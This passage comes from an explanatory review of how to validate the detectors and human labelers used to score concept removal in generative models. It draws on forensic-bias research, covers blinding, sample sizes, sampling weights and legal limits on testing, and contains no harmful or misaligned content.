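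Overlap between training and test examples is a related fault. Khan and colleagues cite work on another benchmark, GEMMU, which criticizes tests that reuse the examples from the removal itself, since a model may suppress those and still answer new questions about the same subject. Their own checks found a different kind of overlap. The question set MMBench has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts about half of the questions to be forgotten in the set to be kept as well. A removal method trained on that split is told to both forget and keep the same questions, so its score is a poor measure of how well it forgets.

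### When one detector validates another

Researchers sometimes defend a detector by showing that it agrees with another one, as George and colleagues did with their vision-language judges. If two detectors disagree on 2% of pictures, their error rates must add up to at least 2%. The total could be much higher, though, because both detectors can be wrong about the same picture.

Suppose two detectors each recognize 60 of 100 nude pictures. If their misses are unrelated, they should both flag about 36 pictures and both miss about 16, so they agree on about 52. If they miss the same 40, they agree on all 100, even though neither detector is more accurate than before.

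A second detector is therefore useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Unlike NudeNet, which locates body parts, Open-NSFW2 gives the whole picture one score. However, it derives from a network that Yahoo trained on photographs and released in 2016, so both detectors may struggle with painted or distorted figures. In the Receler test, changing from NudeNet to Open-NSFW2 reduced the apparent gain from 59% to 53%, which is only about a quarter of the way to the 34% found by people.

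The object tests in the same paper are less independent than they look. InceptionV3 guided the removal and ResNet-50 scored it. The paper argues that using a different architecture prevents circular evaluation, but both networks learned from ImageNet. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that image networks with different architectures tend to make mistakes on the same pictures, while their mistakes overlap with people's only slightly more than chance would predict. Shared mistakes could make guidance look more effective than it is, but here guidance improved the score for only one of the four methods. Even before guidance, ResNet-50 recognized the removed objects in at most 1.2% of pictures on average.

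### What happened with text representations

Researchers who work on text ran into circular validation years earlier. A language network turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation, which may encode an attribute that later systems should not use, such as the author's gender. To remove the attribute, researchers often train a probing classifier, a small model that predicts it from the representation, and change the representations until the classifier fails. They may then cite the same classifier's failure as proof that the attribute is gone.

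In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets for tasks such as predicting sentiment. They also trained a classifier to predict the race, gender or age of each tweet's author from the network's representations, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier on the same representations, and the new classifier predicted the attributes well above chance. Using a larger classifier or several at once during training reduced this leakage of information but did not reliably stop it.

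*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) gives a purer example of circularity. One well-known method measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "he" to "she", then removed that component from words that should be neutral, so the bias was certain to disappear by that measure. But words with the same original bias were still close together. A new classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words identified the original bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% before the removal. For a second removal method, accuracy fell only from 99% to 97%.

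One response was to repeat the removal. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction that classifier uses, trains another, and continues until no linear classifier can predict the attribute. Nonlinear classifiers, which can separate groups along a curve, could still recover gender from the result.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raised the more basic objection that the classifier may be using something other than the concept. If most tweets by women in the training data are cheerful, for example, a classifier for gender can predict better by using cheerfulness. They proved that a classifier is likely to use such features even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing whatever the classifier uses can then damage the model's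 information about cheerfulness and leave some of its information about gender. They confirmed in experiments on synthetic data, tweets and pairs of sentences that removal left part of the concept behind and could destroy information the model needed for its main task.

The same could happen with images. If NudeNet relies partly on bare skin, a removal method guided by its scores may remove sleeveless dresses and leave nudity in a style that NudeNet doesn't recognize.

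Later researchers made narrower claims. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended removal to some kinds of nonlinear classifier, but the protection did not carry over reliably to other kinds. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula after which no linear classifier, including any trained later, can predict the concept better than a constant guess. The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. A score of zero from NudeNet shows only that NudeNet itself detected no nudity.

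### Whether circularity can be harmless

Same-detector scoring may be defensible when the detector defines the target. Suppose an app blocks every picture that NudeNet scores above 0.6, and a developer alters a model so that its pictures get through. NudeNet's output is then the ground truth, and any other detector would be worse for the test. The developer would still need to test on new prompts and seeds.

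This defense is sound, but it covers only the claim that NudeNet flags few pictures. Papers on concept removal usually claim that the nudity is gone, which is a claim about what people would see. For guided Receler, NudeNet flags 2.6% of pictures, but people would see nudity in 21.8%.

A circular test can also give useful evidence when a method fails it. NudeNet chose the training pictures for the guided version of EAP, yet it still flagged 6.9% of that model's images. Shared blind spots can't explain this result, because they would lower the figure. False alarms could, but people found nudity in 18.6% of the model's images. A bad score from the guiding detector is therefore more informative than a good one, provided someone checks that the flags are real.

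Using a detector during removal can help. In these tests, guidance reduced nudity for all four methods by every count, including the human count. But the guiding detector's score is not independent evidence that the removal worked.

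## Examiner bias and blind testing

People's knowledge and expectations can change what they see in a fingerprint or a picture. PCAST describes two forms of this bias. In contextual bias, irrelevant background information influences a judgment, as when a fingerprint examiner hears that the suspect has confessed. In confirmation bias, people interpret evidence, or look for more of it, in a way that fits what they already believe. The two overlap. PCAST counts the influence of another examiner's verdict, which may have contributed to the error in the Mayfield case, as confirmation bias, although the verdict is also background information.

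### Experts who contradicted themselves

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes the best-known experiment, which tested five working fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints in case archives that the expert had declared a match in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then gave each expert their own old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested at some unannounced time, so they thought this was ordinary work. They could use their usual equipment and take as long as they liked, and they were told to ignore the background information.

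Only one expert called the pair a match again. Three called it a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide.

Four of the five experts changed their verdicts, which gives a 95% interval of 28% to 99% for the share of experts who would do so. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the others had changed their minds, roughly a tenth would still have proved susceptible. That is right only if the misleading context caused the changes. Curley, Munro and colleagues object in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that the study had no control group. Experts sometimes change their verdicts even without a misleading story.

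The retest by Ulery and colleagues gives a rough baseline: under conditions designed to minimize bias, examiners failed to repeat about 11% of their identifications after seven months. If each of Dror's five experts had the same 11% chance of changing, four or more would change in only about one in 1,500 experiments. The right baseline could be higher, because five years had passed in Dror's experiment and some pairs of prints produce much less consistent verdicts than others. But even a baseline of one in three would give this result less than 5% of the time. The context therefore very probably had an effect, though five people are too few to show how large it was.

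The story was also an unusually strong hint. Someone who hears that a pair of prints is a famous false match has good reason to doubt their own judgment, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of weaker hints.

A second experiment by Dror and Charlton used more ordinary hints. According to slides from the National Academies, six experienced examiners each received eight sets of prints that they had judged before. In some cases they were now told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that they changed 17% of their earlier judgments after such a hint. That is no more than eight changes out of at most 48 judgments, and about five would be expected from the baseline of Ulery and colleagues, so on these figures alone the excess could easily be chance. Reviewers nevertheless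 often cite the experiment as a replication.

Hall and Player (2008) randomly assigned fingerprint experts to read about either a forgery or a more emotional crime, according to student notes titled *Hall and Player's emotional context in latent prints (2008)* (2017). The two groups' final decisions did not differ significantly, according to another set of notes, *criminal psychology topic 2*. This does not directly contradict Dror's results, since a shocking crime may upset an examiner but doesn't suggest which answer is correct.

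DNA evidence may be open to the same influence. In one rape case, a laboratory concluded that it could not exclude a suspect from a mixed DNA sample. Another suspect had testified against him in exchange for a lighter sentence. Dror and Greg Hampikian gave the same material to 17 other examiners without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original laboratory. But the study had no randomized comparison group of examiners who were told about the case, and Curley and colleagues describe another study in which 108 laboratories varied widely in how they interpreted DNA mixtures, so ordinary disagreement between examiners could explain much of the difference.

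A computer's output can also bias people. When examiners compared a crime-scene fingerprint with candidates from a database search, they were much more likely to falsely match it to a candidate near the top of the computer's list than to one near the bottom. Seeing NudeNet's scores before labeling images could bias a person in a similar way.

A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, covered 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Most of this research points toward bias, but Curley and colleagues note weaknesses including small samples, misused statistical tests and no account of how the researchers randomized participants. In earlier experiments with students, Dror's group found that emotional context mattered only when the fingerprints were ambiguous. Context therefore seems able to change verdicts on unclear samples,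 but how often it does so in real casework is still unknown.

### How laboratories can limit bias

Willpower is unlikely to prevent bias, since Dror's five experts had been told to ignore the story, but examiners tend to think it can. In a survey by Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), reported in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, examiners were more likely to see bias in other forensic fields than in their own, and least likely to see it in their own judgments. Fewer than half supported blind testing.

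The alternative is to control what examiners know and when they learn it. A laboratory can start by dividing the work between a case manager and an analyst, as *Regarding Champod, editorial* (Risinger, Thompson and Jamieson, 2014) recommends. The case manager talks to the police, reads the whole file and passes on only what the analyst needs. Deciding what the analyst needs takes some expertise. A firearms examiner may have to know how heavily someone used a gun after the crime, because wear can change the marks it leaves. Cuellar accepts such information if it is relevant to the comparison. A confession isn't relevant, because it doesn't change the marks.

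The analyst then follows the rule that the FBI adopted after the Mayfield case, recording the features of the crime-scene print before seeing any print from a suspect. PCAST wanted the FBI to promote this rule in every fingerprint laboratory, and to have examiners separately document anything they add during the comparison. Anyone reviewing the case can then see which features the examiner noted only after seeing the suspect's print. In a fuller version, called sequential unmasking, the case manager also releases relevant but potentially biasing information in stages, in the order least likely to bias the analyst.

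Next, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's verdict, because agreement between them would otherwise be weak evidence. Some researchers would also give the examiner a lineup of about six prints, most of them from people with no connection to the case, instead of the suspect's print alone. An examiner who receives only one print knows that the police suspect its owner, even when the file is hidden, and the lineup addresses this bias.

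Finally, managers can hide test cases in the ordinary workload so that examiners don't know they are being tested. This measures any errors that bias causes but doesn't prevent them. PCAST asked the FBI Laboratory to make such tests routine within four years.

### Whether hiding the context does harm

Some forensic scientists think this approach misunderstands their job. In the Sydney Declaration of 2022, sixteen of them from six countries argued that the core of forensic science is the study of traces in context. Undark's *When does context become bias?* (2025) compares the problem to a doctor's use of family history, which can point toward the right diagnosis or the wrong one. An investigator deciding which objects at a crime scene to test needs to know what may have happened there.

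Risinger and colleagues argue that when context influences an examiner's judgment of whether two prints match, a court may count the same fact twice. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that a suspect left a print at 1 to 100, a confession raises the odds 20-fold, and the resemblance between the prints raises them 50-fold. The odds are then 10 to 1. If the examiner's opinion already reflects the confession and the jury adds the confession again, the odds become 200 to 1.

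Context can also make an examiner accept a weaker resemblance as a match. William Thompson modeled this, and *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that lowering the threshold for a match in response to irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

Christophe Champod, a fingerprint researcher, raised a different objection in an editorial titled "Research focused mainly on bias will paralyse forensic science". He accepted that bias exists but feared that blinding would cut forensic scientists off from investigations, and that a focus on bias would draw effort away from understanding traces and developing better criteria for a match. Risinger and colleagues answer that a case manager can stay in touch with the police while the analyst works blind, which is convincing for laboratories with enough staff. They also point out that Champod had recently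 published government-funded research on fingerprint criteria, so bias research had not taken all the money. This shows only that the two kinds of research could coexist in 2014, though they would compete only if funds were really short.

*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* agrees with Champod on the long-term goal. It favors measurement and statistical models over human judgment, and gives bias as one reason for the change. Until such models replace examiners, laboratories need protections against bias, most of which are procedural.

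For concept removal, hiding the context is easy, because a short script can rename and shuffle the outputs. The case for hiding it is also clearer than in forensic work, because the test is supposed to find out whether removal worked, so its labels can't assume that it did. Suppose a blurred torso is 20 times as common in nude images as in clean ones. If half of a model's images are nude, about 95% of those with a blurred torso are nude, but if only 1% are nude, the figure drops to 17%. A labeler who knows that removal worked, and wants to be right as often as possible, should call all the blurred torsos clean. This minimizes mistakes on individual images but misses every nude image in the group.

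### Bias in the choices around a detector

An image classifier receives only pixels, with no information about which model made a picture or which result the researchers want. But the researchers know both, and they make many of the decisions that turn the classifier's scores into a result.

Rechecking flagged images can easily bias a comparison. Suppose a new removal method and an older one each leave nudity in 40 of 1,000 images. For each method, the detector finds 20 of the 40 and wrongly flags 20 clean images, so both score 4.0%. If the researchers then remove the false alarms for only their own new method, its score falls to 2.0% while the older method's stays at 4.0%. The new method now looks twice as good, even though every correction was accurate. Rechecking both methods would restore the tie at 2.0%, but each score would still omit the 20 images with nudity that the detector missed.

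Deciding when to stop tuning can have a similar effect. If a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true flag rate of 3%, and tests each on 1,000 images, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 2.2% on average. A fresh test of the chosen version would show about 3%, but the developer may sincerely believe that the last round of tuning helped.

Changing the detector is the hardest choice for outsiders to judge. *VisualErase* had good grounds for replacing NudeNet with its own decision rule, given NudeNet's false alarms. But the change also made its method the clear winner under an attack where it had done worse than two rivals when scored with NudeNet. Researchers are more likely to investigate a detector when it makes their own method look bad. If *VisualErase* had chosen the rule using other teams' models and published it before scoring its own, readers would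 not have to wonder whether that happened here.

### Prompted models as biased examiners

A prompted vision-language model reads instructions, so context in the prompt can directly influence its verdict. A researcher might write, "This image comes from a model that no longer produces nudity. Check whether any nudity remains." The first sentence doesn't describe the image, but it suggests the expected answer. An example answer that is always "absent" could have the same effect, as could a statement that a "present" verdict will delay the model's release.

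If the judge scores 50 images in one conversation, its context for the last image also includes its first 49 verdicts. Scoring each image in a new conversation prevents this.

A judge of text may also be biased by style, giving higher scores to long or short answers, or to phrasing like its own. That second bias would matter if a company used one of its models to score another. Hiding the model's name would not help, because the style is in the answer. Using a judge from a different model family partly guards against this, as long as people check its verdicts on both models.

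These are reasons to test a judge, and the experiment is much easier than Dror's. Researchers can score the same 1,000 images with a neutral prompt and again with one that adds a sentence about the removal. They should also run the neutral prompt twice, a control the 2006 study lacked, because a model that samples its answers can change some verdicts by chance. If the added sentence turned 30 verdicts from "present" to "absent" and 10 the other way, the share of images judged to contain the concept would fall by two percentage points, although the images were identical. If the repeat run produced about ten changes in each direction, the added sentence would be the likely cause of the difference.

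Some instructions are meant to change the verdict. EBSG instructed Qwen to treat a topless person as a partial violation, which defined the target much as a laboratory defines a match. A useful rule is that the prompt may describe what counts as nudity but not where the picture came from or what anyone hopes to find.

### Hiding the model from human labelers

Human labels are the ground truth for all these detectors, so bias in the labels spreads to everything calculated from them. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls this spread of bias from one stage of work to the next a bias cascade.

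Suppose an altered model leaves nudity in 40 of 1,000 images, and a detector flags 20 of them and nothing else. If the labelers expect the removal to have worked, they may decide that ten of the 20 nude images the detector missed are too unclear to count. The nudity rate then appears to be 3% instead of 4%, and the detector's sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 50%. Dividing the detector's 2% flag rate by that sensitivity also gives 3%, which seems to confirm the labels, but the sensitivity was calculated from those same biased labels.

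Blind labeling guards against examiner bias, and *VisualErase* and *SHIFT* both used it. Balaji and colleagues also hid the detectors' verdicts from the labelers, which is as important as hiding the model's identity, because database rankings biased fingerprint examiners.

Blinding can still fail if the outputs reveal which model made them. An altered model that keeps giving confused refusals is easy to recognize after a few examples. Researchers can check for this by asking labelers to guess which model made each output. When the removed concept is nudity, labelers may guess well even if the blinding worked, because nudity itself suggests that a picture came from the original model. Researchers should therefore compare guesses only among pictures with the same label. If labelers can tell the models apart even among pictures they all called clean, something other than nudity is revealing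 the source.

The prompt can also bias a labeler. Someone who reads "a nude woman by a lake" will look harder for nudity, or see it in a vague shape. But the labeler needs the prompt to judge whether the picture follows it. As in the ordered examination of fingerprints, the labeler could record whether nudity is present before seeing the prompt.

### Who runs the test

PCAST notes that nearly all American crime laboratories have close ties to the prosecution, and that these ties can lead to errors through subtle bias or open pressure. In a 2009 report, the National Research Council recommended removing public laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. *Forensic Evidence* describes this as one of the report's clearest demands. Houston, which had disbanded its police laboratory twice in three years, replaced it with an independent forensic center despite considerable political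 resistance.

The record of other laboratories shows that outside approval alone is not enough. In North Carolina, a 2010 investigation found that agents at the state laboratory had withheld or distorted evidence in more than 230 cases over 16 years. One analysis counted at least 50 major American laboratories that reported fraud, failed proficiency tests or similar problems between 2005 and 2011, and 28 of them held national accreditation. Independence might not have prevented these problems, since a badly run independent laboratory can make the same mistakes.

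Independence and blinding also solve different problems. An independent examiner can still be biased by hearing about a confession. Blinding the examiner doesn't stop a manager in a police laboratory from ordering new tests only when the results disappoint the police.

In research on concept removal, the team that invents a method usually also chooses the rival methods, the prompts, the detector and the decision rule, and reports the score. A company that releases an altered model may do the same with more money at stake. This doesn't make the scores false, and developers often know best where their method is likely to fail. But even if they hide the model names from every labeler, they still control these choices.

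Outsiders have done some of this work. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared ten altered models. But they also measured the accuracy of their own replacement detector, so another team should test the detector before anyone relies on it.

Testing someone else's removal is easy if the altered weights are public, but often they are not. VisualErase could compare only methods with public code or a suitable altered model, and the available methods varied by concept. For example, SalUn is missing from its comparison of methods for removing Van Gogh's style.

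## How to design a validation study for a removal detector

A validation study measures how often a detector is wrong on the outputs it will judge. Researchers should start by writing down the claim the removal score will support, because different claims need different evidence. To rank two removal methods, they need the detector's error rates on each method's outputs, measured precisely enough to tell whether a gap of a point or two is real. To claim that fewer than 1% of one model's images show nudity on ordinary prompts, they can test only that model on a representative sample of such prompts, but they need a good estimate of how often the detector misses nudity.

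### Rules to fix in advance

The study needs a definition of the content for the people who supply the ground truth, and a decision rule for the detector. Researchers should decide how the definition treats hard cases before anyone sees them. For nudity, these include blurred bodies, statues and pictures with no person in them. For text, they include gibberish and refusals that leak part of the answer. The decision rule should specify the detector's version, threshold, label list and unit of counting, or the exact wording of the prompt if the detector is a prompted model. Any tuning of the threshold should use different prompts and outputs from those in the study.

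The plan should also state how poor a result would rule the detector out, and the researchers should publish the plan, with a date, before they generate any outputs. Khan and colleagues required a gap of at least 15 percentage points on one of their checks. One of their settings reached 14, and they excluded it instead of moving the threshold.

### Checks to pass before interpreting a score

That threshold is part of what Khan and colleagues call a validity-gated audit, a set of conditions a removal test must meet before anyone interprets its scores. They trained their vision-language models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, including 100 to be removed later, and trained the reference model on only the other 900.

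The original model must have learned the material to be removed. It must beat the reference model by at least 15 points on the questions to be forgotten, which is about three standard errors with 100 questions. The two models must score within three points of each other on the remaining questions, and no question to be forgotten may have a duplicate among them. MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people's profiles, failed the 15-point requirement. The original model answered only 18.9% of the questions to be forgotten correctly and the reference model 6.2%, and this gap of 12.7 points was too small to tell good removal methods from bad ones. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark would have passed with a threshold of 12 points. The cassette players in the 2023 object test had the same problem.

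The scorer must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues tested a lenient scorer, which accepted any answer containing the correct option's letter, by running it again with a wrong letter as a placebo. When the prompt left out the list of options, an untrained model scored 87% with the correct letter and 84% with the wrong one, so the scorer barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even with the options listed, the scorer could overstate accuracy after removal. One altered model tended to list several letters, and the lenient scorer put its accuracy on the forgotten questions at 90% instead of 67%.

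The last condition is that the code does what the researchers think it does. The team reintroduced known bugs one at a time. With correct code, training raised accuracy 31 points more on the questions to be forgotten than on unseen questions. Two of the bugs eliminated that extra gain, although both training runs finished without an error message.

The reference model's accuracy is also a better target than zero. The references answered 77% to 85% of the "forgotten" questions correctly, because other knowledge was often enough to work out the answer. A method that pushes accuracy far below that level has damaged the model. With the most aggressive training on one benchmark, six removal methods ranked by how few forgotten questions they answered correctly came out in exactly the reverse order when ranked by closeness to the reference. Similarly, an image generator trained without any Van Goghs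 would still occasionally produce a swirling sky that a style classifier attributes to him.

The audit used a single training run for each reference, models from one family, and multiple-choice questions with known answers, so it doesn't measure how often a detector errs on open-ended text or pictures. It does suggest two easy checks for such a detector. Researchers can ask a prompted judge about a character who isn't in the pictures, and they can run an unaltered copy of the original model through the whole pipeline as if it had been altered. If the copy's score falls by more than chance would explain, the pipeline has a fault.

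### Drawing and labeling the outputs

The study should use outputs from the altered models that the detector will judge, generated from the prompts named in the removal claim. Ordinary prompts and attacks need separate samples, because NudeNet's false alarms were far more common under attack. The detector's verdicts should not influence the choice of prompts. One image from each of 1,000 prompts is much better than 50 images from each of 20.

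At least two people then label each output without knowing which model made it or what the detector decided. A third person settles disagreements by a rule in the study plan. The correction formulas of Lee and colleagues assume that labelers agree or that a rule set beforehand resolves their differences. Labelers should be able to mark an output "unclear", and the researchers should calculate the results twice, once counting these outputs as forbidden and once as clean.

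### How many outputs to label

The usual formula for the number of forbidden outputs needed to estimate a sensitivity is

number needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

Estimating a sensitivity near 80% to within five points requires about 246 outputs that truly contain the forbidden content (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025). Such outputs are rare after removal. If they make up 2% of the total, people would have to label about 12,300 random outputs to find 246.

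| True share of forbidden outputs | Random outputs to label, margin of 5 points | Random outputs to label, margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,460 | 620 |
| 2% | 12,300 | 3,100 |
| 0.5% | 49,200 | 12,400 |

Clean outputs are much easier to find. About 1,500 of them are enough to estimate a specificity near 99% to within half a point.

These numbers assume independent outputs, an assumption that Hendricks and Neumann criticized in forensic studies. If forbidden images come in groups of five from the same prompt, and the correlation between the detector's verdicts within a group is 0.3, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The study then needs about 541 forbidden outputs instead of 246. Researchers can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation.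 Fiedler resamples in units that match the design of the test, which here would mean resampling all the images from a prompt together instead of single images.

The best mix of labels depends on the claim the study must support. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling a small pilot set of about ten forbidden and ten clean outputs. The detector's error rates on that set are then used to divide the remaining labels between the two types so that the corrected rate is as precise as possible. If 2% of outputs are truly forbidden and the detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%, their variance formula gives about seven clean outputs for every forbidden one. A study meant mainly to measure misses would need a larger share of forbidden outputs.

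### Labeling the flagged outputs and a sample of the rest

A detector's verdicts can reduce the number of outputs people need to label. Suppose the detector scores 10,000 outputs and flags 200. People label all 200 and find that 150 are forbidden. They also label a random 500 of the 9,800 unflagged outputs and find that five, or 1%, are forbidden. At that rate, the detector missed about 98 forbidden outputs.

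| | Forbidden | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (all labeled)** | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| **Unflagged (estimated from 500)** | About 98 | About 9,702 | 9,800 |

The estimated sensitivity is 150 out of 248, or about 60%. The 95% interval is wide because the estimate depends on only five images. Finding five in 500 is compatible with a true share from 0.3% (32 misses and 82% sensitivity) to 2.3% (227 misses and 40% sensitivity).

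Ignoring how the outputs were sampled would make this calculation badly wrong. The detector flagged 150 of the 155 forbidden outputs that were labeled, which would give a sensitivity of 97% without weighting. But each forbidden output in the unflagged sample represents almost 20 unflagged outputs and has to be weighted accordingly. Ordinary prediction-powered inference fails here for the same reason. In their analysis of the method, Chen and colleagues assume that outputs are chosen for labeling at random, regardless of the detector's verdict. With these 700 labels, the unweighted formula would estimate the rate of forbidden content at about −6%, while the weighted estimate is 248 in 10,000, or 2.5%.

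This design improves the sensitivity estimate only slightly. It gives the sensitivity to within about 21 percentage points either way, compared with about 23 for a plain random sample of 700 outputs, which would contain about 17 forbidden ones. To get within five points, people would have to label roughly 4,600 of the unflagged outputs. The design improves the estimate of the false positive rate much more. All 50 false alarms are in the flagged group, which puts the rate at 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 0.7%. A random sample of 700 would contain only three or four false alarms, giving an interval of about 0.1% to 1.5%. After successful removal, the corrected score depends mostly on the false positive rate.

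A second detector can help find forbidden outputs that the first one missed. If people label a larger share of the outputs that only the second detector flags, they will probably find more of these misses for the same effort, but they need to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They also need to sample the outputs that neither detector flags, because both detectors may miss the same forbidden outputs.

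### Reporting the results and repeating the study

The report should give the sensitivity and the false positive rate, each with its interval and raw counts, for every altered model and every kind of content, because a single pooled figure would hide any differences between them. The report should also include Youden's J for each model, as Fiedler recommends.

Public bodies have already published guidance on parts of this. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organizations evaluate and document how well their testing methods work, but it sets no error rates or sample sizes. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests is more specific. It calls for sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and it advises against rechecking only the samples on which a new test and the reference standard disagree.

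A different team should then repeat the study with its own prompts and labelers. Suppose one team measures a sensitivity of 80% and the other 70%, each on 246 independent forbidden outputs. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so it probably comes from differences in the teams' prompts, models or definitions. Users of the detector need to know which of these caused it.

### Content that testers may not freely make or keep

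The design so far requires researchers to produce forbidden outputs and show them to people, which is usually illegal for child sexual abuse material. The British Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from testing whether an AI model could produce such material, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not verify that their safeguards worked. He said the same of extreme pornography and of intimate images made without consent.

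The British government responded with a legal defense for "authorised testers", which the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* says include technology firms and child safety charities. The bill containing the defense became law on April 29, 2026, but a minister must make regulations before anyone can be authorized. Both Houses must approve a draft of those regulations, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*.

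The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offense to make, adapt or possess a tool for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offense was not yet in force in August 2026. According to a government factsheet, it is not aimed at AI developers, and ministers can permit organizations to possess such tools for testing. Even so, researchers should be careful about retraining an altered model to see whether the concept comes back, which is a common test of removal. For this content, retraining could amount to adapting a tool to create illegal images.

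As of 2025, US federal law banned possession of computer-generated sexual images that look like photographs of a real child, with no exception for testing AI models. A British authorization would not protect a team working in the United States. The two countries' laws on AI-generated abuse images also differ, as *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses, so international teams need legal advice in each country.

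Researchers without authorization have to use substitutes, such as pictures of adults to validate a nudity detector and ordinary pictures of clothed children and adults to validate an age estimator. Both sets are legal, but the results don't show how well the two detectors would work together on abuse images, because an age estimator that relies on clothing or setting might fail without them. Matching files against a database of known abuse images, as British border officers do, can't replace a detector, because a newly generated picture isn't in the database. A better arrangement is to send the detector to an organization that can legally hold the images, whose staff could run the study and return only the counts.

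A test set for weapons knowledge could itself teach someone dangerous information. The most common substitute is the WMDP benchmark (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, with the most sensitive ones filtered out. Because scoring only requires checking the chosen letter, WMDP can't validate a detector that reads free text for dangerous instructions. Researchers could partly test such a detector on harmless laboratory procedures, by checking whether it can tell complete, workable instructions from ones missing a crucial step. A few cleared experts would still have to check it on real material in private.

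### Whether validation costs too much

New models and removal methods appear constantly, but developers should be able to run a study like this for each one if the outputs are pictures. If labeling a picture takes ten seconds, three people who each label all 700 outputs in the example above need about six hours in total. The 12,300 random outputs would take them just over 100 hours, which is a lot for one paper but not for a company about to release a model.

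Expert judgments take far longer. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of research papers, about nine and a half minutes each. At that speed, one expert would need 111 hours to judge 700 answers, although a short answer about a pathogen should be quicker to judge than a criticism of a long paper. To avoid repeating the exercise, the researchers built a benchmark that applies the experts' criteria automatically. Of the three models they report on it, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an F1 score of 50.5% out of 100%. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to compare them with experts to find out.

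Researchers could reduce the work of validation by sharing it. Most papers on removing nudity use the same few detectors, so one large public study of NudeNet on many altered models could serve all of them. If NudeNet's error rates proved stable across those models, each new removal method would need only a smaller check, which would catch a collapse in sensitivity but not a modest decline. For example, in a check of 20 forbidden outputs, if NudeNet's sensitivity had fallen from 75% to 25%, it would flag about five. The confidence interval of 9% to 49% would clearly exclude the old figure, but the check would miss a fall to 65%.

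To find 20 forbidden outputs, people must label about 1,000 random ones if 2% are forbidden, and about 20,000 if only 0.1% are. When forbidden outputs are that rare, people can test directly whether the concept was removed, without validating the detector. If they label 500 independent random outputs and find nothing forbidden, the true rate on those prompts is probably below 0.6%, whatever the detector's sensitivity. A team that can't label that many outputs can still publish its score as the share of outputs that the detector flagged, without claiming that the concept is gone.
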